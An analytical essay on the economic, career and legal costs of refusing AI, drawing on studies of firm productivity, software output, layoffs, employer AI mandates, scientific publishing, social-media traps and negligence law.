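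Historians disagree about whether the old looms caused the decline. William Lazonick blamed the way the industry was organised. Spinning and weaving firms were mostly separate, and automatic looms needed stronger yarn, so a weaving firm couldn't get the full benefit of them unless the spinners changed their methods too. In his view, each firm made a sensible decision, but the industry suffered.

Lars Sandberg, in *Lancashire in Decline* (1974), defended the mill owners by comparing how profitable each technique was. Lancashire had plenty of skilled weavers who could run ordinary looms cheaply, so the labour that an automatic loom saved was worth less than in America. Once orders collapsed, mills had even less reason to buy new looms, because looms they had already paid for were sitting idle. On this view, the decline was much of the reason mills did not adopt automatic looms.

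Sandberg's argument seems stronger for the years before 1914, when the industry was still growing with its old looms. Lazonick's explanation fits better afterwards, when the industry badly needed to reorganise and mostly failed to. Either way, when non-adopters in a trade are shrinking, the trade may be shrinking for some reason other than their failure to adopt. The same problem affects any comparison between firms that use AI and firms that don't.

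### Productivity, sales and profit at firms that use AI

In a survey of European companies, those that used AI produced roughly 20% more per worker than those that didn't, but they were also larger, more innovative and less short of money. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to isolate AI's own effect. They matched each firm in the European Union with similar American firms, and used the American firms' rate of AI adoption in place of the European firm's own decision. They estimated that AI raised output per worker by 4%. Medium and large firms got most of the gain, and adopters didn't cut jobs.

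A gain of 4% in output per worker lowers total costs by less than 4%, because wages are only part of a firm's costs. The adopters also paid higher wages and used more capital per worker. The average adopter therefore probably saved less than the 4% that cost the holdout 12% of its profit in the two-firm model. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate a difference in the level of productivity, which under the share formula reduces the holdouts' share only once unless the difference keeps growing. Their data cover 2019 to 2024 and count big data analytics as AI, so they provide little evidence about the systems that firms were buying in 2026.

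Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, found a larger effect at publicly listed American companies. They used records of when each company installed AI products to compare adopters with companies that hadn't yet adopted. The adopters' productivity, measured as the value they added with given amounts of labour and capital, rose by about 8.9% relative to the others. Productivity at the non-adopters fell, by 0.7% according to the slides for the paper, *AI, Productivity, Innovation*. One possible explanation for this small fall is that they lost business to adopters. The figure is among the few estimates of how AI affects firms that go without it.

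The adopters' operating costs didn't change significantly. They spent more on research and filed more and better patents, so they probably put pressure on competitors through new products more than through lower prices. The patents in the study date from 2011 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of how researchers measure AI use in firms, describes work by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson on American firms between 2010 and 2018. Firms that invested in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products, and most of the growth was at larger firms. A French study in the same review linked AI adoption to higher sales and employment between 2018 and 2020.

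Profits are harder to interpret because adopters often pay for the change before they benefit from it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that, among large American companies outside the technology sector, those in the early stages of adoption had net profit margins two to three percentage points lower than those with little or no AI. Companies that had built AI deeply into their business had margins 12.6 points higher. When the study compared companies in the same sector and year, only the deep adopters' advantage remained statistically significant. Some of that advantage may be due to companies that expected to gain most from AI investing most in it. A company that refuses AI may therefore be slightly more profitable for a while than competitors that are still experimenting with it.

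*Mapping AI into Production* reports a randomised trial of 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those that received it found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The largest gains went to the most successful tenth, so a typical startup gained much less. The trial compared firms that knew more about using AI with firms that knew less, and didn't test what happens to a firm that refuses it. Still, it suggests that adopters could pull further ahead as they learn how to use AI.

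### More code, but not many more customers

Software firms ought to be under the most pressure, because AI is especially good at programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The officer measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes the company has accepted. The study uses records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

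The company reached the target after ten months. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers whose AI use hadn't changed also submitted more. After allowing for that, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain estimates of the effect of adoption, though the researchers think these methods underestimate a gain that builds up over time.

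As the company produced more code, its monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review took over much of the work. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring, but this is a crude measure of quality.

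To estimate roughly how this might affect a firm's costs, suppose a developer costs $15,000 a month. At 21.2 pull requests a month, each costs about $710. With 1.46 times as many and $856 of AI spending, each costs about $510, or 28% less. If programming makes up a fifth of the firm's total costs, the total falls by less than 6%. According to He and colleagues, the company is an unusually favourable case, since it gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and encouraged them to experiment. In code from before 2022, the gain from adoption was only about 12% and might have been due to chance.

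More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who used every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. People still had to review the code and manage the releases, and AI sped up those steps much less. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so a firm can't easily make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

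The same limit would apply to translation. If writing first drafts takes 60% of a bureau's working time, and AI makes the drafts instant and changes nothing else, the bureau can complete at most two and a half times as many translations. If people then spend longer correcting the drafts, the gain is smaller.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for an effect on customers in four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since the middle of 2025, sharply on two of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen, and a growing share of new apps found hardly any users. A developer who refuses AI therefore has more competitors, but they don't seem to be taking many more of her customers. The data don't cover software sold to businesses or improvements to existing apps, so she could be losing customers in ways the study would miss.

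People who use AI are also getting harder to compare directly with people who don't. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that AI slowed experienced developers by about 20% in early 2025. It began a larger trial that August, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps.

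### Where holdouts are already losing

The clearest losses are in markets for pictures. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, and focuses on established artists who didn't take up AI as their main tool. After a popular image generator launched, these illustrators posted significantly fewer pictures, and viewers bookmarked illustrations less often. Comic artists lost much less, because a comic needs the same characters and style from one picture to the next. This difference matches the two-firm model's prediction for products that AI can imitate to different degrees.

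Buyers of stock images, the ready-made pictures used in advertisements and on websites, also switched to AI. In December 2022, one large marketplace began allowing AI images if sellers labelled them, though it excluded them from some categories. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied how the market responded to this policy in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. According to an account of the work by Stanford's business school, the total number of images for sale soared, while the number of human-made images fell dramatically. Buyers preferred the AI images even though they were labelled. Some of the fall in human-made images may have come from artists who switched to AI. The researchers conclude that AI is likely to crowd out firms that don't use it.

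In these markets, AI can make a complete product for almost nothing, and one picture of an office worker is about as good as another. Most firms sell something for which AI does only part of the work, and the measured gains for them are mostly too small to drive out an otherwise healthy firm that refuses AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues don't expect this to change quickly. They predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. That forecast may be too low, since the gains at the software company grew with practice and much of the other evidence comes from older AI systems.

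An average also hides firms with thin margins. In the earlier example, a price cut of 6% pushed the translation bureau into a loss. A cut of a few percentage points could therefore close such a firm long before AI becomes cheap enough to threaten the rest of the trade.

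## Workers and professions: hiring, promotion and reputation

A worker who refuses AI competes mostly with colleagues. One of the bureau's translators might move to a competitor that uses AI for first drafts and ask to keep translating from scratch. Her new employer can compare her weekly page count with everyone else's. It can also make AI use a condition of promotion, however many pages she finishes. If she goes freelance, nobody can order her to use AI, but clients will compare her prices and delivery times with those of translators who use it.

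Small differences in output matter more when employers rank people, because falling slightly behind colleagues can mean losing a whole salary. Suppose an employer scores its staff every year, the scores follow a bell curve, and the employer promotes the top tenth and lays off the bottom tenth. At first, everyone has a 10% chance of each. Then nearly everyone adopts AI, and their scores rise by half a standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average employee and one who outscores 69% of the staff. A holdout who works as well as before now has a 3.7% chance of promotion and a 22% chance of being laid off.

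### Layoffs among people who rarely use AI

The most detailed figures on layoffs come from Gallup's February 2026 survey. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, it covered more than 23,000 American workers, including 660 who were unemployed because their employer had eliminated their job. Gallup asked respondents how often they used AI and used a statistical model to estimate their chance of being laid off. Among technology workers, it was 18% for those who used AI less than once a month and about 6% for those who used it at least monthly. The gap was smaller in other industries.

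Across all industries, James and Pendell found that 62% of laid-off workers were non-users of AI, compared with 50% of employed workers. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. Yet only 1% of the laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason for their layoff.

Employers gave a different account. The Spokesman-Review cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that companies cited AI in about 40% of job-cut announcements in May 2026, more than any other reason. Workers may not know why their employer chose them for layoffs, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Both figures also mostly concern AI taking over people's work, and someone who loses her job that way might have lost it even if she had used AI every day.

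Gallup's figures don't show that refusing AI caused the layoffs. A technology company's programmers have more use for AI than its event planners do. If the company cuts its events team, people who rarely use AI lose their jobs more often, even if none of them refused it. Gallup adjusted for industry, but James and Pendell acknowledge that differences in role or skill could still explain the gap. The group that uses AI less than monthly also includes late adopters and people whose employers don't provide it.

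The survey also counted only people who were still unemployed. A programmer who lost her job in November and found another in January would count as employed. If people who use AI find new jobs faster, perhaps because employers screen candidates for AI skills, their layoff risk would look too low, and the gap could come partly from hiring. That would still be bad for people who refuse AI, but they would have more trouble finding a job than keeping one.

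The technology estimate is also based on few people. Only 13% of the 660 laid-off workers, which would be fewer than 100, came from that industry.

A threefold difference in layoff risk, even if real, could arise without employers targeting people who refuse AI. In the ranking example, if employers lay off 6% of AI users, everyone else's risk rises to 18% if they score 0.64 standard deviations lower on average. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management, suggests that frequent users may get more done. He also thinks some employers may be monitoring how often people use AI, which would hurt people who refuse it even if they worked just as fast.

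### Employers that require AI

Some large employers track whether their staff use AI. In February 2026, the consulting firm Accenture began recording how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools each week. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), which reprints a Financial Times report, describes an internal email telling associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. Staff in 12 European countries, in some joint ventures and in the division that serves the U.S. government are exempt. Managers who refuse to use AI could therefore miss out on promotion in some countries but not others.

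In its 2026 performance reviews, the accounting firm KPMG began grading employees on how well they met its AI goals, as Burleigh (2026) reports in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*. Amazon's home-security business Ring requires anyone applying for promotion to explain how they use AI. In 2025, the head of the Microsoft division responsible for the programming assistant GitHub Copilot told staff that AI was "no longer optional". ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad, wait until AI mandates start* reports that she also urged managers to consider AI use when evaluating employees.

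It is hard to tell how many companies require employees to use AI. The newsletter post *Adopt or Else* (Jordamøn, 2026) cites an AIResumeBuilder.com survey of 1,295 American business leaders, in which 58% said their companies had this requirement. One in ten of those leaders said their companies fired people who refused, or about 6% of all the leaders surveyed. These figures can't describe American firms in general, because only a quarter of firms told the Census Bureau in autumn 2026 that they used AI.

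Another survey comes from Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. TechRadar's *‘You’re effed’: Palantir CEO says AI ‘will destroy humanities jobs’* reports that 77% of the executives surveyed would be less likely to promote people who abstain from AI. The survey also found that 29% of employees had "sabotaged" their company's AI plans, but ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* reports that sabotage included skipping AI training and declining to use the tools. Writer benefits if executives worry about refusal and employees worry about their careers. Executives' actual promotion decisions may also differ from what they told the survey.

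Mandates change the selection argument because they can punish refusal even where AI gives adopters no advantage. Two people familiar with Accenture's policy told the Financial Times that some of the required tools were poor. A manager who worked better without them would still have too few log-ins. She could meet the requirement and still refuse AI by logging in every week and then closing the window. But that wouldn't work at a company like Meta, where reviewers want to see what employees have achieved with AI.

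Compulsory use can also change people's minds. Sales staff at a Chinese online education company had an AI tool for choosing trial teachers for prospective customers, but they underused it, according to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*. Researchers working with the company made them use the tool for a while, mainly to test its performance fairly. CUHK Business School reports that the staff kept using it after the requirement ended, which the researchers hadn't expected. People who had avoided the tool out of habit or doubt may have learned that it worked. Someone who objects to how developers train AI would have less reason to change her mind after a successful trial.

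In November 2026, several reports described workplace AI mandates backfiring. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article in which Stanford management researcher Arvind Karunakaran says employees can use a lot of AI without creating much value. A report he co-wrote found that mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later tend to feel devalued and do just enough to comply. He recommends encouraging people to experiment and share what works. Most holdouts would probably find that easier to accept than a quota.

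Some bosses have begun restricting AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a recruiting company's chief executive who banned AI-written internal messages after receiving too many. Another threatened to fire the next person who sent unedited ChatGPT text. These are individual cases, and a company that bans AI-written messages may still require AI for other work.

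Jordamøn also lists the payments company Klarna among companies that have pulled back. Klarna's chief executive said the AI customer service was of "lower quality" and the company would hire people again. This retreat from replacing workers with AI could create jobs for holdouts without letting them refuse AI once hired.

### The penalty for using AI

People who use AI can damage their reputations too. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker studied this in *Psychological Reactions to Subordinates' LLM Use at Work* (The Leadership Quarterly, 2026). They ran five experiments with financial incentives and a field study of academic supervisors, according to People Matters' *Employees who use ChatGPT may be trusted less by managers*.

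In an experiment described in HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026), participants supervised people who wrote social media posts. Each supervisor could accept a worker's report of how long the job had taken or ask for proof. Supervisors accepted the report 68% of the time when the worker had written the posts alone, but only 24% when the worker had used AI.

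The experiment measured only whether supervisors trusted the hours workers reported, not how they judged the quality of the posts. A worker with a chatbot can produce a post in a minute and claim an hour, so a supervisor has good reason to check her hours even if he likes her work. In further experiments, though, lower trust was associated with worse performance ratings and lower perceived suitability for promotion. Among the academic supervisors, those whose graduate students made wider use of AI trusted the students less.

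The penalty for using AI depended heavily on the employer's policy. People Matters and AGI's *Lavoro* (2026) both report that it was no longer statistically significant when the organisation encouraged AI, while HealthDay reports that encouragement reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Both accounts could be accurate if the remaining gap was small enough that it might be due to chance. When the organisation had no policy, the penalty was similar to the one under a ban. According to the researchers, most companies still had no dedicated AI policy in late 2025, so workers who refuse AI may have a reputational advantage in many workplaces. They probably have little or no advantage at a firm like Accenture.

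In an experiment by the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, managers paid lower bonuses to decision-makers who overrode an AI system's advice, even when those decision-makers had worked harder and made better decisions. According to TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, the researchers warned that such penalties teach employees to follow bad advice. The decision-makers rejected only particular recommendations, which is milder than refusing AI altogether. But if managers treat the AI's answer as the safe choice, someone who refuses to use AI has to defend every mistake as their own.

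*The transparency dilemma*, a report of thirteen experiments, found that disclosing AI use reduced trust across many kinds of work, from analysis to art. This gives workers a reason to hide their AI use, since they can then work faster and keep the reputation of someone who works without it. A worker who refuses AI then has to persuade her boss that she did the work herself. If he assumes that everyone uses AI, she could be distrusted as much as an AI user while still working more slowly.

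Refusing AI may be more useful to managers when they deal with staff. HR Dive reports a survey of 1,100 American professionals about supervisors who write messages with AI. More than 80% considered a supervisor sincere if the AI had helped only a little, but only 40% to 52% did if it had helped a lot. Employees minded the use of AI less in meeting reminders than in personal messages. A manager who writes her own condolences may therefore gain some trust, though she could do that and still use AI for everything else.

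### What refusing might cost a scientist

Science offers the best measurements of how AI users and non-users fare in a profession, because papers and citations are public and careers depend on them. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. The expected time before a junior scientist first led a research project was 7.33 years for AI users and 8.70 years for non-users.

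Most of this research used older AI methods, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in measurements, so it provides little evidence about a biologist who refuses chatbots but has used image classifiers for years. The study also can't fully establish that AI caused the difference.

Counting anyone with at least one AI paper as a user also skews the comparison, because prolific scientists have more chances to qualify. Only 0.75% of the papers in the study used AI. If those papers were spread among scientists at random, someone with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of having at least one, while someone with 30 would have a 20% chance. AI users would then have more papers on average even if AI didn't help them. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for AI users when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but the threefold gap probably overstates how much scientists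 lose by not using AI.

The study also suggests some possible advantages for scientists who refuse AI. Teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams, so a beginner may find more places on teams without AI. Research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and clustered where data were plentiful. A scientist who refuses AI could study a question with little data and face fewer competitors who use AI, although she might also have fewer readers.

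*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before journals accept them, to study researchers' use of chatbots. It dated each author's adoption to their first paper whose abstract a detector flagged for signs of AI writing. Compared with similar non-adopters, adopters' output rose by 36.2% on a site used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, 52.9% on one for biology, and 59.8% on one for the social sciences, law and humanities.

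*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that dating AI adoption by an author's first flagged paper can produce a spurious rise in output. For example, a detector might flag 15% of papers at random while AI has no effect on output. The month before an author's first flagged paper can't contain a flagged paper, and the more papers an author produces in a month, the less likely it is that none are flagged. If papers arrive at random, output in that month is therefore 15% below normal on average. Output then returns to normal, which looks like a rise of 1/(1 − 0.15) − 1, or about 18%.

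They repeated the analysis for the physics and mathematics site, but flagged abstracts that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find" instead of abstracts with signs of AI. These meaningless flags produced about as large a rise. The AI detector also produced a rise, though a smaller one, when they applied it to a period before ChatGPT existed.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the dating problem was real but too small to explain their whole result. They identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared the same authors' output in early 2022 and early 2024. This comparison avoids the dating problem but has no control group, so a general rise in submissions could affect the result. They also compared adopters with a group that included later adopters, and found a much smaller difference. The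 table converts the estimates to percentages where necessary.

| Comparison on the physics and mathematics site | Rise in output |
| --- | --- |
| Original study | 36% |
| Repeat of the original analysis by Renault and colleagues | 43% |
| Abstracts flagged for an ordinary word | 45% |
| Abstracts flagged at random | 35% |
| AI detector applied before ChatGPT | 12% |
| Same authors in early 2022 and early 2024 | 17% to 25% |
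| Adopters and a control group that included future adopters | 7% |

The reply makes a modest association more believable than either the original figure or zero. For a scientist who writes four papers a year, a 7% gain is about one extra paper every three and a half years, while a 25% gain is one extra paper a year. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused either gain. A researcher with several papers to finish has more reason to try AI, and would have posted more papers even without it. But the data end in June 2024, and systems available in late 2026 can help with much more than writing.

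How much people lose by refusing AI also depends on who they are. In the original study, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained between 43.0% and 89.3%, depending on the site, while authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% and 46.2%. The dating problem could have inflated all these figures, but AI plausibly helps people most when they write in a second language. If so, a Japanese chemist who refuses it would give up more than a British one. The British chemist would lose some of the advantage that fluent English used to give her, whether or not she refused AI.

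Writing more papers doesn't necessarily bring more recognition. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may rely more on the author's reputation and university. That would help a well-known professor who refuses AI, but a doctoral student who refuses it would have fewer papers and no reputation to compensate.

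### Freelancers and artists

Freelancers don't have to satisfy an employer's AI policy, but they can lose work quickly. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the freelance marketplace Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). In the months after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed occupations, such as writing, got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less than those in less exposed ones. A strong record of past work didn't protect them.

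The study compares occupations, so it doesn't show whether freelancers who refused AI lost more than those who used it. Some clients probably stopped hiring anyone because they could use ChatGPT themselves. A translator can't win those clients back just by adopting AI and working faster, so the total fall in earnings overstates how much refusing AI costs her.

The drop in bookmarks that Kim and colleagues found on Pixiv comes closer to measuring what illustrators lose by refusing AI, because the illustrators they followed hadn't made AI their main tool. Bookmarks measure attention rather than income, but an illustrator whom nobody notices will have trouble finding commissions. The fall in human-made stock images is harder to interpret because it doesn't distinguish artists who left the market from those who switched to AI.

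An individual worker who refuses AI has one advantage over a whole trade that refuses it, because she doesn't need many customers. If twenty clients in a city insist on human translation, they could keep one freelance translator busy all year, but they couldn't support every translator who would like to refuse AI.

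## When the alternative to AI disappears: networks, services and legal standards

Other people's use of AI can make it harder to refuse AI even without price competition. A freelance translator with twenty loyal clients, for example, doesn't have to match anyone's price. But she could still be forced to use AI if her clients began sending jobs through a system that only AI software can use, if the suppliers she relies on closed, or if a court decided that careful translators check their work with AI.

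### Being the only one left out

A product has network effects when its value depends on how many people use it, as when a phone becomes more useful because more friends have one. For a holdout, it matters more whether a popular product also makes life worse for people who don't use it.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this among more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students how much money they would want for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question assuming that the other participants at the student's university would also get an offer to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or want to receive, to have all the participants at their university deactivate together. The answers had real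 stakes, because the researchers later drew a random payment and offered it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept it.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would want to receive for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Would want to receive for leaving if others got the same offer | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

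The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist.

These figures also imply that the average user would be $79 worse off as the only person on campus without TikTok than if nobody had it. She loses $24 if everyone uses TikTok instead of no one, and another $55 if she is the only one to leave. For Instagram, the total is $53. Among students who didn't use the platforms, 83% would have paid something for others to leave TikTok and 56% for others to leave Instagram.

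The true cost could be higher, because "everyone" meant only the students who took part. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), the researchers promised to go ahead with the joint deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Students who thought the researchers were more likely to reach that target were willing to pay more for the deactivation. But the share of users who feel trapped is uncertain. By the payment measure, 60% of TikTok users would have been better off without the platform on campus, but when asked directly, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it.

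Users' most common reason for staying on the social platforms was fear of missing out, which 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave as their main one. The researchers also asked about navigation apps, and only 5% of respondents wanted a world without them. Much of today's AI use resembles navigation more than social media. A translator whose competitor drafts contracts with a chatbot isn't excluded from any conversation.

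AI would create the same fear if people began to meet, publish or trade through it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to culture. Once AI systems handle much of a society's discussion and entertainment, people who avoid them lose contact with others. People might eventually need AI to access some parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Kulveit and colleagues offer this as a possibility and don't measure how far it has gone.

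The comparison with lawyers also suggests a partial solution. Just as someone who knows no law can hire a lawyer, a holdout could pay someone else to deal with AI systems for her. This wouldn't satisfy a holdout who objects to buying AI output.

Companies can also profit from making it harder to stay out. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) reports research from UNSW Business School in Australia which found that platforms can keep users without addicting them, as long as leaving is worse than staying. The 2023 paper by Bursztyn and colleagues gives the example of Apple's messaging app, which shows texts from other companies' phones in green bubbles that some iPhone users look down on. A company that sold AI assistants could similarly let them arrange meetings with each other in seconds, while everyone else had to arrange meetings by email.

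### When suppliers and teachers disappear

Refusers also depend on services that survive only while enough other people pay for them. Cash in Sweden is an example. The share of people who had used cash for their most recent purchase fell from 39% in 2010 to 9% in 2020, according to surveys by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank.

A shop's cost of handling cash falls much more slowly than the number of customers who use it, because somebody still has to count the till and take the money to a bank. If a shop receives 1,000 payments a week and spends €200 a week on handling cash, each cash payment costs €0.51 to handle when 39% of payments are in cash, and €2.22 when 9% are. Many Swedish shops stopped accepting cash, and many bank branches stopped handling it. Each decision made cash less useful to the people who still preferred it, and gave them another reason to get a card.

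Most Swedes probably switched because they found cards and phone payments more convenient, so the fall from 39% to 9% doesn't show how many switched unwillingly. But the effect on committed cash users was the same whatever other people's reasons for switching.

The translation bureau relies on dictionary software, freelance proofreaders and colleagues who take its overflow work. If the software company adds AI to every version of its dictionary, the owner has to find another supplier, keep using an old version or relax her ban. A large enough community can sometimes supply its own tools, as some Amish workshops do, but a bureau of twelve translators can't easily publish its own dictionaries.

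Skilled people are even harder to replace, because they take years to train. Kulveit and colleagues describe what they call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it, so the money goes into AI instead. With fewer skilled people available, firms come to depend on AI sooner, which seems to confirm the original expectation.

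For instance, suppose a student can train as a translator for €30,000, including the wages she gives up, and would then earn €3,000 a year more than in her next-best job. Ignoring interest, she would recover the cost after ten years. A thirty-year career would gain her €60,000. If she expects AI to take over the work after eight years, she would expect to lose €6,000 and choose another career. Her decision depends on her forecast, so she may decide not to train even if AI never becomes good enough to replace translators.

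If enough students decide this way, translation courses close and the bureau can no longer replace translators who retire. Clients who would have preferred a human translator then turn to AI because they can't find one. Someone who thought the forecast was wrong could gain from the shortage, since the remaining translators could charge more. If the extra earnings rose to €5,000 a year, training would pay for itself in six years, and the student would enrol even if she expected only eight years of work, provided a course was still open.

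Kulveit and colleagues give no figures for how many people have stopped training for work they expect AI to do. Their argument is most worrying for professions with long training. A shortage of translators may raise fees within a year, but a student who starts training in response won't be ready to work for several more years.

### When a common practice becomes a duty

In most countries, professionals who fail to take reasonable care can be liable for the harm they cause. What counts as reasonable changes with the available tools. A famous American case concerned two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, which were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. The tugs passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, and a gale later sank one barge from each tow. Four other tows had taken shelter after radio weather reports warned of increasing winds. The radios on the Montrose and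 the Hooper belonged to their masters personally and weren't working.

In *The Tj Hooper*, the appeals judge Learned Hand (1932) held that tugs without working radios were unseaworthy and that their owner was liable, even though only one tug line supplied radios. A good radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection for barges that couldn't manoeuvre in a storm. Hand wrote that common practice usually shows what is prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts have the final say.

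The ruling is somewhat less radical than this sentence suggests. Hand noted that there was no settled custom, since some tugs had sets and others didn't, so he wasn't condemning a universal practice. Quimbee's study guide *The T.J. Hooper* also mentions trial testimony that radio use was almost universal. Hand rejected the idea of a general custom of equipping tugs with radios, though many crews had brought their own.

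In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed this kind of reasoning as a formula. Someone is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would only reduce the probability of harm, P is the size of the reduction.

Suppose a serious mistake in a medical leaflet would cost a translation bureau's client €500,000. Checking software that uses AI costs €2,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of such a mistake from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an average loss of €2,500 a year, which is more than it costs, so the bureau is negligent without it. If the software also introduces new mistakes, with a chance of 0.2% a year, the benefit falls to €1,500 and the bureau can reasonably refuse the software.

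The formula does not clearly account for the owner's objection to how developers trained the software. A court might count it as part of her burden, but the client who suffers the loss may not share her objection.

English medical law gives professional opinion more weight. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that under the 1957 Bolam case, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper. The 1997 Bolitho case added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Doctors who refuse AI are therefore fairly safe from negligence claims as long as enough respected colleagues work without it for good reasons. This protection weakens as those colleagues adopt AI or retire, even if the remaining doctors practise as before.

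Berz argues that doctors have a duty to use an AI system only when a responsible institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge when to rely on it. In her view, it is not enough that the system outperforms the average doctor. This would protect doctors who refuse AI only until those conditions are met. English courts already treat guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence as strong evidence of good practice. A doctor who departs from them has to explain why, and a general dislike of AI would probably not be a good enough reason.

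### What courts and professional bodies said in 2026

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, stated that professionals can be liable for failing to use AI. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026) reports that the test is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism would have used it. The taskforce's examples include a radiologist who doesn't use an accurate and affordable tool for finding tumours, and an auditor who doesn't use AI to search for anomalies in more transactions than people could check. The statement isn't a court ruling, though judges have adopted the group's earlier statements.

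The taskforce's example for lawyers leaves more room to refuse AI. In it, a solicitor fails to tell a client that an AI-assisted tool could review a large volume of documents. A solicitor who refuses to use AI could still give this advice. She might lose the client to another solicitor, but she would probably avoid the lawsuit.

American lawyers and judges have mostly made predictions. In January 2026, the federal judge Jesse Furman said that going without AI might one day be malpractice. According to Semafor's *New York judge flips the AI malpractice debate* (2026), he also said that clients might contest bills for thousands of hours of work that AI could have done much faster. Such disputes would put price pressure on lawyers who refuse AI, this time through the courts, because they might not be able to charge for all the extra hours they worked.

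The law professor David Simon expects the standard of care for doctors to depend on how widespread AI is in each subspecialty. In Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026), he says the standard will change gradually, "in fits and starts". The article also cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66% of physicians reported using AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. That figure covers AI use in general, so it doesn't show that any one diagnostic tool has become standard. In Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, the head of the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI says doctors and nurses could face lawsuits for not using AI once professional groups write it into their guidelines.

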